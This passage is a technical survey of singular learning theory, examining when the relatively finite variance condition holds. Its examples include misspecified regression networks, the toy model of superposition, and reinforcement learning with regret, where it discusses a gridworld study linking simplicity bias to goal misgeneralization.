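Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove more general versions of the limit, including one for models with free parameters. The usual penalty for extra parameters cannot determine which model is favored in the long run, because it grows like log n while the random difference in fit grows like √n. Suppose one of two equally wrong regular models has ten more parameters than the other, and the log density ratio between their best distributions varies as much as it does for the 0.3 and 0.7 coins. At n = 10,000, the penalty is 46 and the difference in fit has a standard deviation of 85, so the larger model is still favored in about 29 percent of samples. At n = 1,000,000, it is favored in about 47 percent.

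One proposed remedy is to average the posterior over many datasets resampled from the original one. If the resampled datasets are as large as the original, the averaged probability of either of two equally good models is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in the limit. If they are suitably smaller, it converges to 1/2. For the two coins, predictions with these averaged weights would have an expected loss per toss 0.059 below L in the first case and 0.087 below L in the second, and this gain would not disappear as the sample grows.

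Any of this can happen at realistic sample sizes without an exact tie. Yang and Zhu also compare biases of 0.42 and 0.6 when the coin is fair. The best distribution is then unique, because 0.42 is slightly better. Still, with 1,000 tosses, the bias of 0.6 receives a posterior probability above 99 percent in 14.8 percent of datasets, and this share stays above 1 percent for every sample size from 36 to 11,611. In a version of the four-species simulation in which one tree is true but has a very short internal branch, a wrong tree receives a posterior probability above 99 percent in 3.8 percent of datasets with 1,000 sites, in 16.6 percent with 10,000, in 9.7 percent with 100,000, and in none with a million or more.

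These near-ties satisfy relatively finite variance, but with a large constant C. For the biases 0.42 and 0.6, the excess loss of the worse coin is 0.0074 and C has to be about 18. The mean difference in fit exceeds the noise when the number of tosses n is greater than C divided by the excess loss, or about 2,400. Replacing 0.42 with 0.401 raises C to about 390 and the required number of tosses to about 950,000.

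## Regression networks that cannot represent the truth

In regression, relatively finite variance is a condition on distances between functions, so we can use geometry to identify both ties and near-ties. Suppose the data are y = true function + standard normal noise, and the model is y = network function + standard normal noise, with the weights in a compact set. No network computes the true function exactly. Let r(x) be the true function minus the best network function, and let δ(x) be another network function minus the best one. Write ‖δ‖² for the average of δ(x)² over the inputs, and ⟨r,δ⟩ for the average of r(x)δ(x).

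### From variance to distance

If ε is the noise at a data point, the log density ratio is half the difference between two squared errors:

f = ½(r + ε − δ)² − ½(r + ε)² = δ²/2 − (r + ε)δ.

Its first two moments are

K = ½(‖δ‖² − 2⟨r,δ⟩),

E[f²] = ‖δ‖² + E[δ²(δ/2 − r)²].

The quantity δ/2 − r is the midpoint of the two network functions minus the true function. If its absolute value never exceeds M, then E[f²] lies between ‖δ‖² and (1 + M²)‖δ‖². Relatively finite variance therefore holds exactly when there is a constant B such that

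‖δ‖² ≤ B·K for every network function.

The excess loss must rise at least in proportion to the squared distance from the best function. When the truth is realizable, r = 0, so ‖δ‖² = 2K and B = 2. If the inputs are fixed, the last term of E[f²] is K², whether or not the truth is realizable.

The weights no longer appear in the condition, so two architectures that compute the same set of functions either both satisfy it or both violate it, even if their learning coefficients differ.

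### The nearest-point test

The best network function is the one nearest to the true function. Now move the true function further away along the same line, from (best function + r) to (best function + t·r) with t > 1. The squared distance from the moved truth to another network function, minus its squared distance to the old best function, is

‖δ − t·r‖² − ‖t·r‖² = ‖δ‖² − 2t⟨r,δ⟩.

The old best function is still a nearest one if this is never negative, which means that 2⟨r,δ⟩ is at most ‖δ‖²/t for every δ. Inserting this bound into the formula for K gives

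‖δ‖² ≤ (2t/(t − 1))·K.

The steps also work in reverse. If the condition holds with some B > 2, we can move the truth out to t = B/(B − 2). So relatively finite variance holds exactly when we can move the truth a little further from the model, along the same line, without changing the nearest function. The condition holds with B = 4 if we can double the distance, and with B = 202 if we can increase it by only 1 percent.

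Learning theorists had found nearly the same test. In *Lower Bounds for the Empirical Minimization Algorithm*, Mendelson (2008) follows the ray from the best function through the truth until it reaches a function with more than one best approximation. If that function is λ* times as far from the best function as the truth is, the second moment of the loss difference is at most a constant times λ*/(λ* − 1) times the excess loss. The factor λ*/(λ* − 1) depends on λ* in the same way that 2t/(t − 1) depends on t, up to a constant.

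The test can fail in two ways. If no B works, there are network functions for which K/‖δ‖² is as small as we like. Because the set of network functions is compact, we can choose a convergent sequence of them along which this ratio goes to zero. If the limit differs from the best function, its excess loss is zero, so the two functions tie for the lowest loss. Otherwise the sequence converges to the best function, and the loss is too flat there, with K shrinking faster than ‖δ‖² along the sequence.

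Curvature can cause this flatness. Take a smooth curve of network functions through the best one, and let θ be the distance along it. If the curve bends towards the truth with radius of curvature R, then near the best function

K ≈ ½θ²(1 − ‖r‖/R),

while ‖δ‖² is about θ². The quadratic term of K disappears when ‖r‖ = R, which puts the truth at the centre of curvature. Watanabe's 2010 counterexample is of this kind, since its curve of means has radius 1 at the best point and the truth is at distance 1. A truth beyond the centre of curvature would have a different nearest point.

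### Convex classes always pass

A class of functions is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. In a convex class, moving a small way from the best function towards another cannot lower the loss, so ⟨r,δ⟩ is never positive. The nearest function then stays the same however far the truth moves along the line, and B = 2 as in the realizable case. Examples include linear regression with bounded coefficients and a network with frozen hidden layers and a trainable last layer whose weights range over a convex set.

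There is a second kind of convexity, which concerns densities instead of functions. A mixture of fixed components with unknown proportions is a convex set of densities. If p0 is the best density in such a set and we mix in a small fraction of another member p, the loss changes at the rate 1 − E[p/p0] per unit of p. This rate cannot be negative, so

E[e^(−f)] = E[p/p0] ≤ 1.

van Erven and colleagues credit this inequality for misspecified convex models to Li's 1999 thesis. It is also the only fact about realizable models that the proof for the realizable case used. Convex density models therefore satisfy relatively finite variance with the same constants, provided that f has an upper bound. Their predictive distribution belongs to the model, so it cannot beat the best density, as it did on Watanabe's curve.

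A model can have a convex set of regression functions without having a convex set of densities. Linear regression with Gaussian noise is an example, because its functions form a convex set but a mixture of two normal densities with different means is not normal.

When a network has trainable hidden layers, the functions it can compute generally do not form a convex set. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proves this for a fixed architecture, except possibly when the activation function is a polynomial. For many activation functions, including ReLU and the standard sigmoid, the set remains non-convex even after adding every function within a fixed distance of it, however large that distance is.

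### A truth inside a circle

A circle is the simplest non-convex model in which the condition deteriorates. Let each data point be a pair of numbers with independent standard normal noise, let the model's means be (cos θ, sin θ), and let the true mean be (s, 0) with s between 0 and 1. The best angle is θ = 0. Fitting a wave √2·cos(x − θ) with unknown phase θ to a true wave whose amplitude is s times as large gives the same excess loss.

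The squared distance between the means for θ and for 0 is 2(1 − cos θ), and

K = s(1 − cos θ),

E[f²] = 2(1 − cos θ) + K² = K(2/s + K).

The ratio of E[f²] to E[f] is therefore 2/s plus a term that is at most 2s. The nearest-point test gives the same 2/s, because the truth can move from (s, 0) as far as the centre, where its distance from the best point is 1/(1 − s) times the original distance. Both kinds of failure occur at the centre, because all angles tie for nearest there and it is the centre of curvature for every point of the circle.

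For every s above 0, K is about sθ²/2 near the optimum. The model is regular there, with λ = 1/2 and m = 1, and the condition holds. λ is the same however close the truth is to the centre, but the singular fluctuation ν grows as the truth approaches it. Since I = 1 and J = s, ν is 1/(2s). For s = 0.01, the summed posterior variance in WAIC's correction approaches 100 for large samples, compared with 1 for a truth on the circle.

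The standard formulas apply only when n is much larger than 1/s². The sample mean is the true mean plus noise of size 1/√n in each direction. The posterior for θ centres on the direction of the sample mean, and that direction is mostly noise until 1/√n falls below s. For s = 0.01, this takes about 10,000 data points. At that sample size, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 5 degrees, but in 16 percent of samples it centres on the wrong half of the circle.

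With a uniform prior on θ, the marginal likelihood is again a Bessel function, so we can compute the expected losses accurately. The table shows the results for s = 0.01. The standard free energy formula in the third column includes its constant term. The standard value for the last column is λ = 0.5.

| n | E[F_n] − nL(w0) | Standard formula | n·(E[G_n] − L(w0)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −27.9 | −47.9 | −11.0 |
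| 10,000 | −51.5 | −46.8 | −4.9 |
| 100,000 | −47.2 | −45.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | −44.6 | −44.5 | 0.63 |
| 10,000,000 | −43.3 | −43.3 | 0.51 |

The expected generalization loss starts below L(w0), as it would at an exact tie. It crosses L(w0) at around 18,000 data points, overshoots the standard value, and then settles. Once n is well above 1/s²,

n·(E[G_n] − L(w0)) ≈ ½ + 1/(8s³n).

So the formula λ/n becomes accurate only when n is also well above 1/(4s³), or 250,000 in this example. The free energy contains a constant of −1/(2s), or −50, which is the average gain in fit from adjusting the angle to the sample. This constant is larger in size than (1/2) log n for any realistic n. Such a constant is compatible with a theorem that only requires the remainder to stay bounded as n grows.

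Making the wave's amplitude trainable as well as its phase removes the difficulty. With amplitudes from 0 up to some maximum, the functions fill a disc, which is convex. Even a truth of amplitude zero then passes the test, although the model is singular there because the phase has no effect.

### Fast and slow rates

The condition has a long history in learning theory, where it separates fast learning from slow. In *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss*, Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1998) study how many data points a method needs to choose a function whose loss is within ε of the best in the class, when the class need not contain the truth. For convex classes of limited complexity, the method needs order 1/ε data points, up to logarithmic factors. For non-convex classes, they give a lower bound of order 1/ε².

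Their proof of the lower bound contained an error, which Mendelson and Williamson (2002) pointed out in *Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes*. They also showed that non-convex classes still allow fast learning for most truths. The learning rate depends on how far the truth is from the functions that have several best approximations in the class. *Correction to "The Importance of Convexity in Learning With Squared Loss"* (Lee, Bartlett and Williamson, 2008) restricts the lower bound to finite-dimensional classes and some others. The restricted bound still covers sums of a fixed number of linear threshold units, which are small neural networks with step activations.

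The Bernstein condition with exponent 1 explains the difference between the two rates. Watanabe's inequality is the log-loss case of this condition. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) derives a bound of order σ/√n on the excess loss of the function that best fits the sample, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss difference. The rate is slow if σ is constant and fast if σ² is at most a constant multiple of the excess loss.

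Intermediate exponents arise when the loss is flat at a unique optimum. *Fast learning rates with heavy-tailed losses* (2016) shows that the exponent is 2/m when the loss grows like the m-th power of the distance from its minimizer. (This m is not the multiplicity.) The exponent is 1 for quadratic growth and 1/2 for the quartic growth on Watanabe's curve.

The lower bound for non-convex classes applies to the worst truth at each sample size n, so any particular truth can still be learned at a fast rate. In the circle example, the maximum likelihood estimate has an expected excess loss of about 1/(2sn) for any fixed s > 0 once n is large. This rate is fast, but its constant is large when s is small. The worst truth for each n is at about s = 1/√n, where the expected excess loss is 0.44/√n. Reducing the expected excess loss to 0.001 takes about 500 data points for a truth on the circle and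 about 196,000 for the worst truth.

Mendelson proves the general version for data without label noise. He takes a truth with two best approximations and moves it a fraction of order 1/√n towards one of them. With probability at least 1/12, the function that fits the sample best has an excess loss of at least a constant times 1/√n. The bad truth changes with the sample size. If the class is small enough, each of these truths eventually becomes easy to learn when it is held fixed as the sample grows. Mehta and Williamson (2014), in *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates*, describe the same situation as hard problems in the neighbourhood of a tie, and note that the constants in the best known upper bounds blow up there.

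An exact tie is harmless by this measure, because it makes no difference which of two equally good functions is chosen. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) therefore uses a version of the Bernstein condition that allows several minimizers, and still obtains the fast rate. Watanabe's condition has to exclude ties because they add a √n term to the free energy.

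Nor does the slow rate apply to predictions that average over the model. At s = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the maximum likelihood estimate has an expected loss 0.0044 above that of the best angle, while the Bayesian predictive distribution is 0.0005 below it. van Erven and colleagues relate such gains to an inequality that they call the central condition,

E[e^(−ηf)] ≤ 1 for some η > 0.

For bounded losses, it is equivalent to the Bernstein condition with exponent 1, apart from constants. If it holds with η = 1, no average of distributions in the model can beat the best single distribution in the model. On the circle, the largest possible η is s, so averaging can help whenever the truth lies inside the circle, and most when the truth is near the centre.

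Watanabe's inequality can also fail harmlessly when the parameter set is unbounded. For a normal model whose mean can be any real number, no constant C satisfies the inequality, but only because of very bad parameters that a small sample is enough to rule out. The central condition still holds with η = 1, and the maximum likelihood estimate has an expected excess loss of 1/(2n).

### Exact failure is rare

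Suppose the input can take only k values, so that a function is a list of k numbers and a set of truths has a volume. Then the truths with more than one nearest function in the model form a set of volume zero. The distance from the truth to the model grows fastest in the direction away from the nearest function. If there are two nearest functions, there are two such directions, so the distance is not differentiable at that truth. But the distance never changes by more than the truth moves, and by Rademacher's theorem any function with this property is differentiable except on a set of volume zero.

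The same is true of every other way to fail the test. For a truth T, let D(T) be ½‖T‖² minus half the squared distance to the model. This is the largest value of ⟨T,g⟩ − ½‖g‖² over all network functions g, so it is a maximum of functions linear in T and therefore convex. By Aleksandrov's theorem, a convex function has a second-order expansion at almost every point. Where D has one, moving the truth by a small step v increases D by at most ⟨g0,v⟩ + A‖v‖², where g0 is the best function and A is some constant. By the definition of D, the increase is also at least ⟨g0 + δ, v⟩ − K for every δ. Together these bounds give

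K ≥ ⟨δ,v⟩ − A‖v‖².

If v is a small multiple of δ, the right-hand side is a positive multiple of ‖δ‖², which gives the relatively finite variance condition. For any architecture whose set of network functions is compact, the condition therefore holds for almost every truth.

With infinitely many inputs there is no natural notion of volume, but results in learning theory suggest the same conclusion. Mendelson's *Obtaining fast error rates in nonconvex situations* (2008) shows that, under mild assumptions, the excess loss satisfies a Bernstein-type condition for every "reasonable" fixed target function, even if the function class is not convex.

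Suppose a network has one hidden layer of tanh units and bounded inputs, and its best function needs fewer hidden units than the architecture provides. Then that function must equal the true regression function. Let r be the true function minus the best one. The spare unit can add c·tanh(vx + b) to the best function, with a small c of either sign, which changes the loss by ½c²‖tanh‖² − c⟨r,tanh⟩. The best function minimizes the loss, so this change is never negative, and r must have zero average product with every such unit. Since tanh is analytic, the same holds for all v and b, including those outside the permitted range. Sums of such units can approximate any continuous function, so r must be zero.

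If the truth is unrealizable, the best network of this type therefore uses all its hidden units. The global optimum can have spare units only when the truth is realizable, and these spare units are what make the network singular and give it a small learning coefficient. It can take a lot of data to show that the last unit is needed. If that unit lowers the average loss by much less than 1/n, a sample of n points contains almost no evidence for keeping the unit.

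### Why some truths still fail

For any fixed architecture with a non-polynomial activation function, some true regression functions fail the relatively finite variance condition. Petersen and colleagues show that the set of network functions is closed if the weights are bounded. The set is also compact, and for large enough bounds it is not convex, because otherwise the class with unbounded weights would be convex, which it is not. Lee and colleagues note in their correction that for every compact, non-convex set, at least one function has two best approximations in the set.

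Without a bound on the weights, some truths have no best approximation, because the class of networks is not closed in the mean-square distance. Petersen and colleagues prove this for every activation function used in practice. When no best approximation exists, the weights grow without limit in any sequence of networks that approaches the lowest possible loss. Watanabe's assumption that W is compact guarantees that an optimal parameter exists, but for such truths the best function depends on the chosen bound.

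At a tie between two separate functions, an arbitrarily small change in the truth can replace the best function with a very different one. *Approximation by neural networks is not continuous* (Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt, 1999) proves that no continuous map takes every target function to a best approximation by a network with a fixed number of hidden units. *Continuity of Approximation by Neural Networks in Lp Spaces* (Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt, 2001) shows that a method cannot be continuous even if it only has to come within a fixed constant of the best error.

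The volume argument treats the truth as randomly drawn, without regard to the architecture. Symmetry can violate this assumption. Suppose that some transformation of the inputs leaves both their distribution and the true function unchanged, and turns every network function into a function that the architecture can compute. Applying it to a best function gives a function with the same loss, so the best function is unique only if it has the symmetry itself. In Nagayasu and Watanabe's experiment, a single sigmoid could not be symmetric without being constant, so a best sigmoid and its mirror image were different functions with the same loss.

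Training methods can create exact symmetries of this kind. If a training procedure flips each image left to right with probability one half, the data distribution is symmetric, and a fully connected network that can compute a function of an image can also compute the same function of the mirrored image. Two different functions then tie for best, unless the best network gives every image and its mirror image the same output.

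Near-ties are also much more common than exact ones. Suppose a model has only two means, (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the truth is drawn uniformly from the unit disc. Exact ties occur only on the vertical line through the centre, which has no area. At n = 10,000, however, the noise in the comparison exceeds the difference in loss for every truth within 0.01 of that line, which is 1.3 percent of the disc. For the circle, the corresponding region is a small disc around the centre, with only 0.01 percent of the area. An approximate symmetry puts the truth in such a region without any coincidence.

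## Local minima above the lowest loss, in supervised and reinforcement learning

Training often pauses or ends at parameters whose average loss is above the lowest the model can reach. *The Local Learning Coefficient* therefore applies Watanabe's theory to any local minimum w* of L(w). It restricts the parameter set to a closed ball around w* in which no parameter has a lower loss. Since w* is optimal within this ball, the definitions apply with w* in place of w0. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses the same construction because a global minimum is rarely accessible in practice.

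### The condition in a ball

The local learning coefficient λ(w*) is the learning coefficient of the model restricted to the ball. The volume that defines it depends only on L, so λ(w*) exists whether or not any variance condition holds. Its link to Bayesian inference is the local free energy formula

F_n(B) = nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m(w*) − 1) log log n + O_p(1),

where F_n(B) is the free energy with the parameters confined to the ball B. The derivation needs two assumptions about the ball. No other minimizer in it may have a smaller coefficient than w*, and relatively finite variance must hold locally:

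E[(log p(X|w*)/p(X|w))²] ≤ C · (L(w) − L(w*)) for every w in B.

If the model contains the truth, the global condition holds under the usual technical requirements, but this does not imply the local condition at a minimum w* above the lowest loss. A parameter that reproduces q has the lowest possible loss, so if the ball contained one, w* would not minimize the loss there. The problem restricted to the ball is therefore unrealizable, even if the model contains the truth. If w* is also singular, neither of the two general arguments for the condition applies.

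A variant of Watanabe's Gaussian example shows that the local condition can fail while the global one holds. Let the truth be the standard normal distribution in the plane, and let the model consist of unit normals whose centres lie on a spiral. At angle θ, between −1 and 1.5, the centre has radius

r(θ) = 1 + θ⁴ − θ⁵.

The radius is zero at θ ≈ 1.32, so the model contains the true distribution. No centre is further than 3 from the origin, so the global condition holds with C = 6.5. Another local minimum lies at θ = 0, where the spiral is at distance 1 from the truth. Near this minimum, the excess loss over its value at θ = 0 is about θ⁴ and the second moment is about θ². The second moment divided by the excess loss therefore grows like 1/θ² as θ approaches 0, and no constant bounds it.

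The volume around θ = 0 gives a local learning coefficient of 1/4. As in Watanabe's example, however, the local free energy contains a term of order n^(1/3), here about −0.39·n^(1/3) on average. This also affects estimates of the coefficient. The standard estimator is

λ̂ = β · (posterior average of nL_n(w) − nL_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n,

where the posterior stays near w* and raises the likelihood to the power β. If one uses the true local minimum θ = 0 as w*, the estimate averages between −2 and −3 at a million data points. If one uses the minimum for the sample instead, as is usual in practice, the estimate tends towards 1/2, because the sample loss is quadratic around its own minimum. Neither value is close to 1/4.

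### The toy model of superposition

*The Local Learning Coefficient* checks this estimator on deep linear networks. Under some assumptions, all local minima of these networks are global, so the check cannot show whether the estimator fails at minima with higher loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a nonlinear network whose local minima have different losses.

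The network compresses six inputs to two numbers and then has to reproduce them. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W consists of six vectors in the plane, one for each input. Each data point has a single nonzero input, chosen at random, with a value between 0 and 1. At the critical points that matter most, some of the vectors form a regular polygon and the others are zero. The 5-gon leaves out one input and has a loss of 0.0687 and λ = 7, while the 6-gon represents all six and has a loss of 0.0482 and λ = 8.5.

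Chen and colleagues divide the parameter set into regions, called phases, each with a point w_α of lowest loss. As in Nagayasu and Watanabe's proof for ties, the region with the lowest free energy dominates, so

F_n ≈ the smallest value over α of [ nL(w_α) + λ_α log n + c_α ].

For small n a phase with a higher loss can have the lowest free energy if its λ is small enough. As n grows, the posterior moves to phases with a lower loss and a larger λ. Chen and colleagues call such a move a Bayesian phase transition. For the step from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, they solve

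0.02055·n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

and get n = 601. The last number comes from the prior density at the two polygons. In their simulations, posterior samples switch from 5-gons to 6-gons between n = 600 and n = 700. The losses in this equation are mean squared errors, but the likelihood printed in the paper has half the squared error in its exponent. With that factor the predicted crossing would be near 1,320, so the simulations presumably used the full squared error.

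The derivation assumes relatively finite variance for the whole model and for each phase. Chen and colleagues do not check either assumption, and neither follows from realizability, because even the 6-gon has a positive loss. One can check the condition directly, and whether it holds depends on the size of the region.

The condition holds in a small ball around a 5-gon. The network has 18 parameters, and small changes in four directions leave its output the same for every data point: rotating the polygon, moving the unused vector (two directions), and changing that vector's bias, as long as it stays negative. The log density ratio f is therefore zero along these directions. In the other 14 directions, the loss rises quadratically, while f changes at most in proportion to the distance. The second moment of f is then at most a constant times the excess loss, just as in a regular model. The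 14 directions also give λ = 14/2 = 7. For the 6-gon, only the rotation is free, so λ = 17/2. Chen and colleagues call such points minimally singular and note that simpler methods than Watanabe's are enough to prove the free energy formula there.

The phases in the simulations are much larger than such a ball. Chen and colleagues assign a posterior sample to the 5-gon phase if the convex hull of its six vectors has five corners and no bias is positive. This phase contains six kinds of 5-gon, one for each input that can be left out. By symmetry they have the same average loss, but their errors on individual data points differ, so essential uniqueness fails, and therefore so does the variance condition.

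The effect on the free energy is of order √n, as for any tie between different distributions. In a given sample, a 5-gon fits best if the input it leaves out happens to be rare or small. With squared error as the loss, the best of the six 5-gons is ahead of a fixed one by about 0.225·√n on average, or 5.5 at n = 600. The equation omits this term, which is not small compared with the complexity difference of 1.5 log n, or 9.6 at this sample size. Including it would move the crossing from 601 to about 980. The agreement with the simulations must therefore depend partly on constants that the equation also omits, or on a sampler that rarely moves from one kind of 5-gon to another. The 6-gon phase does not have this problem, because rearranging the six vectors changes the network's function but not the size of its error on any data point.

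At the 4-gon the variance condition holds and a different hypothesis fails. A 4-gon reproduces four inputs exactly and outputs zero for the other two. If the biases of the two unused inputs are negative, no small change of the parameters can reduce the error on any data point. So f is never negative, and since it is also bounded,

E[f²] ≤ (largest value of f) · E[f].

But the loss is not analytic there, and Watanabe's use of resolution of singularities requires an analytic loss. Raising one of the four active biases slightly above zero increases the loss about five times as much as lowering it by the same amount, because a positive bias also produces an output for inputs that should give none.

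Chen and colleagues propose that Bayesian phase transitions underlie the sudden drops in loss during stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They observe eight kinds of drop, seven of which start at a 4-gon or one of its variants. They have to estimate λ at these points, and some of the estimates are negative at the standard settings. They consider the evidence for a Bayesian counterpart inconclusive in two of the eight cases. A plateau in the loss also does not show that training has reached a local minimum. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* points out that away from a local minimum, the usual estimate measures a response at a finite scale and not a local learning coefficient, because nearby parameters can have a lower average loss than the starting point.

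If the condition fails only at the higher of two minima, the standard formula is still an upper bound on that minimum's average local free energy, up to a bounded term, by Jensen's inequality. The formula can therefore greatly overestimate this average but not greatly underestimate it, so on average the posterior tends to leave the higher minimum later than predicted.

### A posterior over policies

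In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, and training adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action after each observation. There is no true distribution for the model to imitate. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends Watanabe's theory to this setting by replacing the log loss with regret.

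A trajectory τ is the full record of one episode, and r(τ) is its total reward, with later rewards discounted. Let q_w(τ) be the probability of τ under the policy with parameter w. The regret of a single trajectory is

g(τ) = V*(s₀) − r(τ),

where V*(s₀) is the best expected reward that any policy can achieve from the starting state s₀. The average of g under q_w is the regret G(w) of the policy, provided that the model contains an optimal policy.

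The data are n trajectories τ₁, …, τ_n, which policies with parameters w₁, …, w_n have generated. To estimate the regret of a different policy w from them, Elliott and colleagues reweight each trajectory by how much more or less likely it is under w:

G_n(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τ_i)/q_{w_i}(τ_i)] · g(τ_i).

The environment contributes the same factor to both probabilities, so the ratio depends only on the action probabilities of the two policies. The expected value of G_n(w) is G(w). The generalized posterior is then proportional to

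exp(−nG_n(w)) · φ(w),

with the empirical regret in the place of the empirical log loss. The contribution of one trajectory, f(w,w′,τ) = [q_w(τ)/q_{w′}(τ)]·g(τ), takes over the role of the log density ratio. Here w′ is the parameter of the policy that generated τ.

### When no trajectory beats the optimal return

The free energy theorem for optimal policies rests on Assumption 4.1 of the paper, which requires

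g(τ) ≥ 0 for every reachable trajectory τ.

A trajectory is reachable if some policy produces it with positive probability. The assumption therefore rules out lucky episodes, in which the agent earns more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting state. It holds if the environment is deterministic apart from the starting state. The starting state and the actions then determine the whole trajectory, and some policy takes these actions with certainty, so r(τ) cannot exceed V*(s₀). g uses V*(s₀) rather than a single maximum for all starting states because, with a single maximum, an episode that starts next to the goal could have negative regret. If the model also contains an optimal policy, every trajectory that this policy produces has zero regret, because regrets that are never negative can average zero only if almost all of them are zero.

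Under this assumption f is never negative. Suppose that near the optimal set q_w(τ) is at most M times q_{w′}(τ), and let g_max be the largest regret of any trajectory. Then f is at most M·g_max, and

E[f²] ≤ M · g_max · G(w).

This is relatively finite variance with C = M·g_max, by the same argument as for the 4-gon.

The noise is smaller than the condition requires. Suppose an agent chooses between a good lever that always pays 1 and a bad lever that pays nothing, and takes the bad lever with probability p. If the data come from a policy that takes each lever half the time, f is 2p after the bad lever and 0 after the good one. Then G = p and E[f²] = 2p² = 2G², whereas the condition only requires E[f²] to be at most a constant multiple of G. Elliott and colleagues prove in general that f is divisible by u^(2k) in resolved coordinates, whereas relatively finite variance guarantees only divisibility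 by u^k. The bounded term in the free energy, which is random in Watanabe's formula, therefore converges to a constant at an optimal policy.

An earlier version of the paper required only that trajectories of optimal policies have zero regret. Edmund Lau found an error in that formulation, and the November 2026 version also requires g to be non-negative for nearby policies.

Randomness in the environment can break the assumption. Suppose each of two slot machines pays 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise pays nothing. Then V* is 1/2, and a win has a regret of −1/2. Every policy is optimal, but in a given sample one machine has usually paid more than the other, and the posterior moves towards it. If the data come from a policy that uses both machines equally, the average free energy contains a term of −0.40·√n, just as for two equally good coins. If both machines always paid 1/2, g would be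 zero for every trajectory and the term would vanish. Elliott and colleagues suggest that an extension to random environments might build on Nagayasu and Watanabe's work on ties.

### Policies that are only locally optimal

At a local minimum w0 with regret G(w0) > 0, some trajectories have positive regret, and a small change of policy makes some of them more likely and others less likely. The change in f can then have either sign, so the argument from non-negativity no longer works. Elliott and colleagues instead assume a form of relatively finite variance, their Assumption 4.2:

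E[(f(w,w′,τ) − f(w0,w′,τ))²] ≤ C · (G(w) − G(w0)),

for every w near w0 and every w′ in a compact set that contains the parameters behind the data. The expected value is over trajectories from the policy w′. The difference inside the square equals

(q_w(τ) − q_{w0}(τ)) · g(τ) / q_{w′}(τ),

which is the change in the trajectory's probability, multiplied by its regret and divided by its probability in the data. Its mean is G(w) − G(w0). Elliott and colleagues note that one has to verify it at degenerate minima.

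The inequality fails if the policy near w0 can shift probability between trajectories that are equally bad. For example, suppose an agent can take either of two detours, each with a regret of 1, and takes the first with probability p. The regret is 1 for every p. But if the data contain N₁ trajectories with the first detour and N₂ with the second, from a policy that takes each half the time, then

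nG_n(p) = 2p·N₁ + 2(1 − p)·N₂.

This is smallest if the policy always takes the detour that is rarer in the sample. The posterior therefore moves towards that detour purely by chance, and the average free energy contains a term of −0.80·√n. The same freedom to choose between two optimal trajectories would be harmless, because both would have zero regret.

### The gridworld experiment

Elliott and colleagues test the theory's predictions on an 11 by 11 grid, where a mouse moves up, down, left or right to reach a piece of cheese. The reward for reaching the cheese is smaller the longer the mouse takes. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. They train a convolutional network as the policy, using a standard policy gradient method.

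Training passes through up to three phases. In phase 1 the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is. In phase 2 it still heads for the top-left corner, but takes a path through the cheese if there is one. In phase 3 it goes straight to the cheese. The regret falls sharply at each transition, and the estimated local learning coefficient rises. Over 25 training runs with the same settings, the estimates were:

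| Phase | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 328.7 | 85.2 |

These results fit the prediction that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, but they do not test either assumption. Moves in the grid are deterministic, so g is non-negative by design, and the results include no comparison with a grid where moves have random outcomes. The other half of the requirement, that the model contain an optimal policy, holds only approximately, because with finite weights the network's softmax gives every action some probability, including the wrong ones. The network also uses ReLU units and max pooling, which are not analytic.

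Phase 2 may not satisfy Assumption 4.2. If the cheese is below and to the right of the mouse, the mouse walks away from it and earns nothing, whatever mixture of up and left moves it makes. If phase 2 is a local minimum and the network can vary the mixture there, the inequality fails for the reason given above.

The estimates of λ could not show such a failure. Elliott and colleagues draw new trajectories from the current policy at every sampling step, so their estimator is meant to approximate an average over a distribution proportional to exp(−nβG(w)) near the checkpoint, which uses the exact regret G instead of G_n. Without sampling noise in the exponent, the volume of low-regret parameters alone determines the result, whether or not Assumption 4.2 holds. A direct test would compare the two sides of the inequality at policies increasingly close to a checkpoint from phase 1 or 2. This test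 is feasible because the grid is small enough to calculate G exactly.

The assumption matters for the paper's argument about AI alignment. According to the free energy formula, the posterior favours a simpler policy over the optimal one as long as

difference in λ > (n/log n) · difference in regret.

A mouse whose training stops in phase 2 has learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese, and Elliott and colleagues suggest that this preference may cause such goal misgeneralization. The formula for the simpler policy depends on Assumption 4.2. If that assumption fails for the simpler policy but the corresponding assumption holds for the optimal one, the upper bound from Jensen's inequality still applies to the simpler policy, and a term like −0.80·√n lowers its free energy further. The generalized posterior would then, on average, stay concentrated on the policy with the wrong goal for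 longer than the formula predicts.

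## Neural networks trained on real data

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested relatively finite variance directly on a network trained on images or text. Where researchers have verified the condition for networks, they chose the true distribution themselves, usually one that the model contains. Work on real data must either assume the condition or avoid results that depend on it.

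### What the papers assume

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020), which invites readers to apply the theory to deep learning, calls realizability "critical to standard results". It says the theory needs modification without realizability, and refers readers to relatively finite variance in Watanabe's 2018 textbook. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) lists this condition as an extra assumption under its older name, renormalizability.

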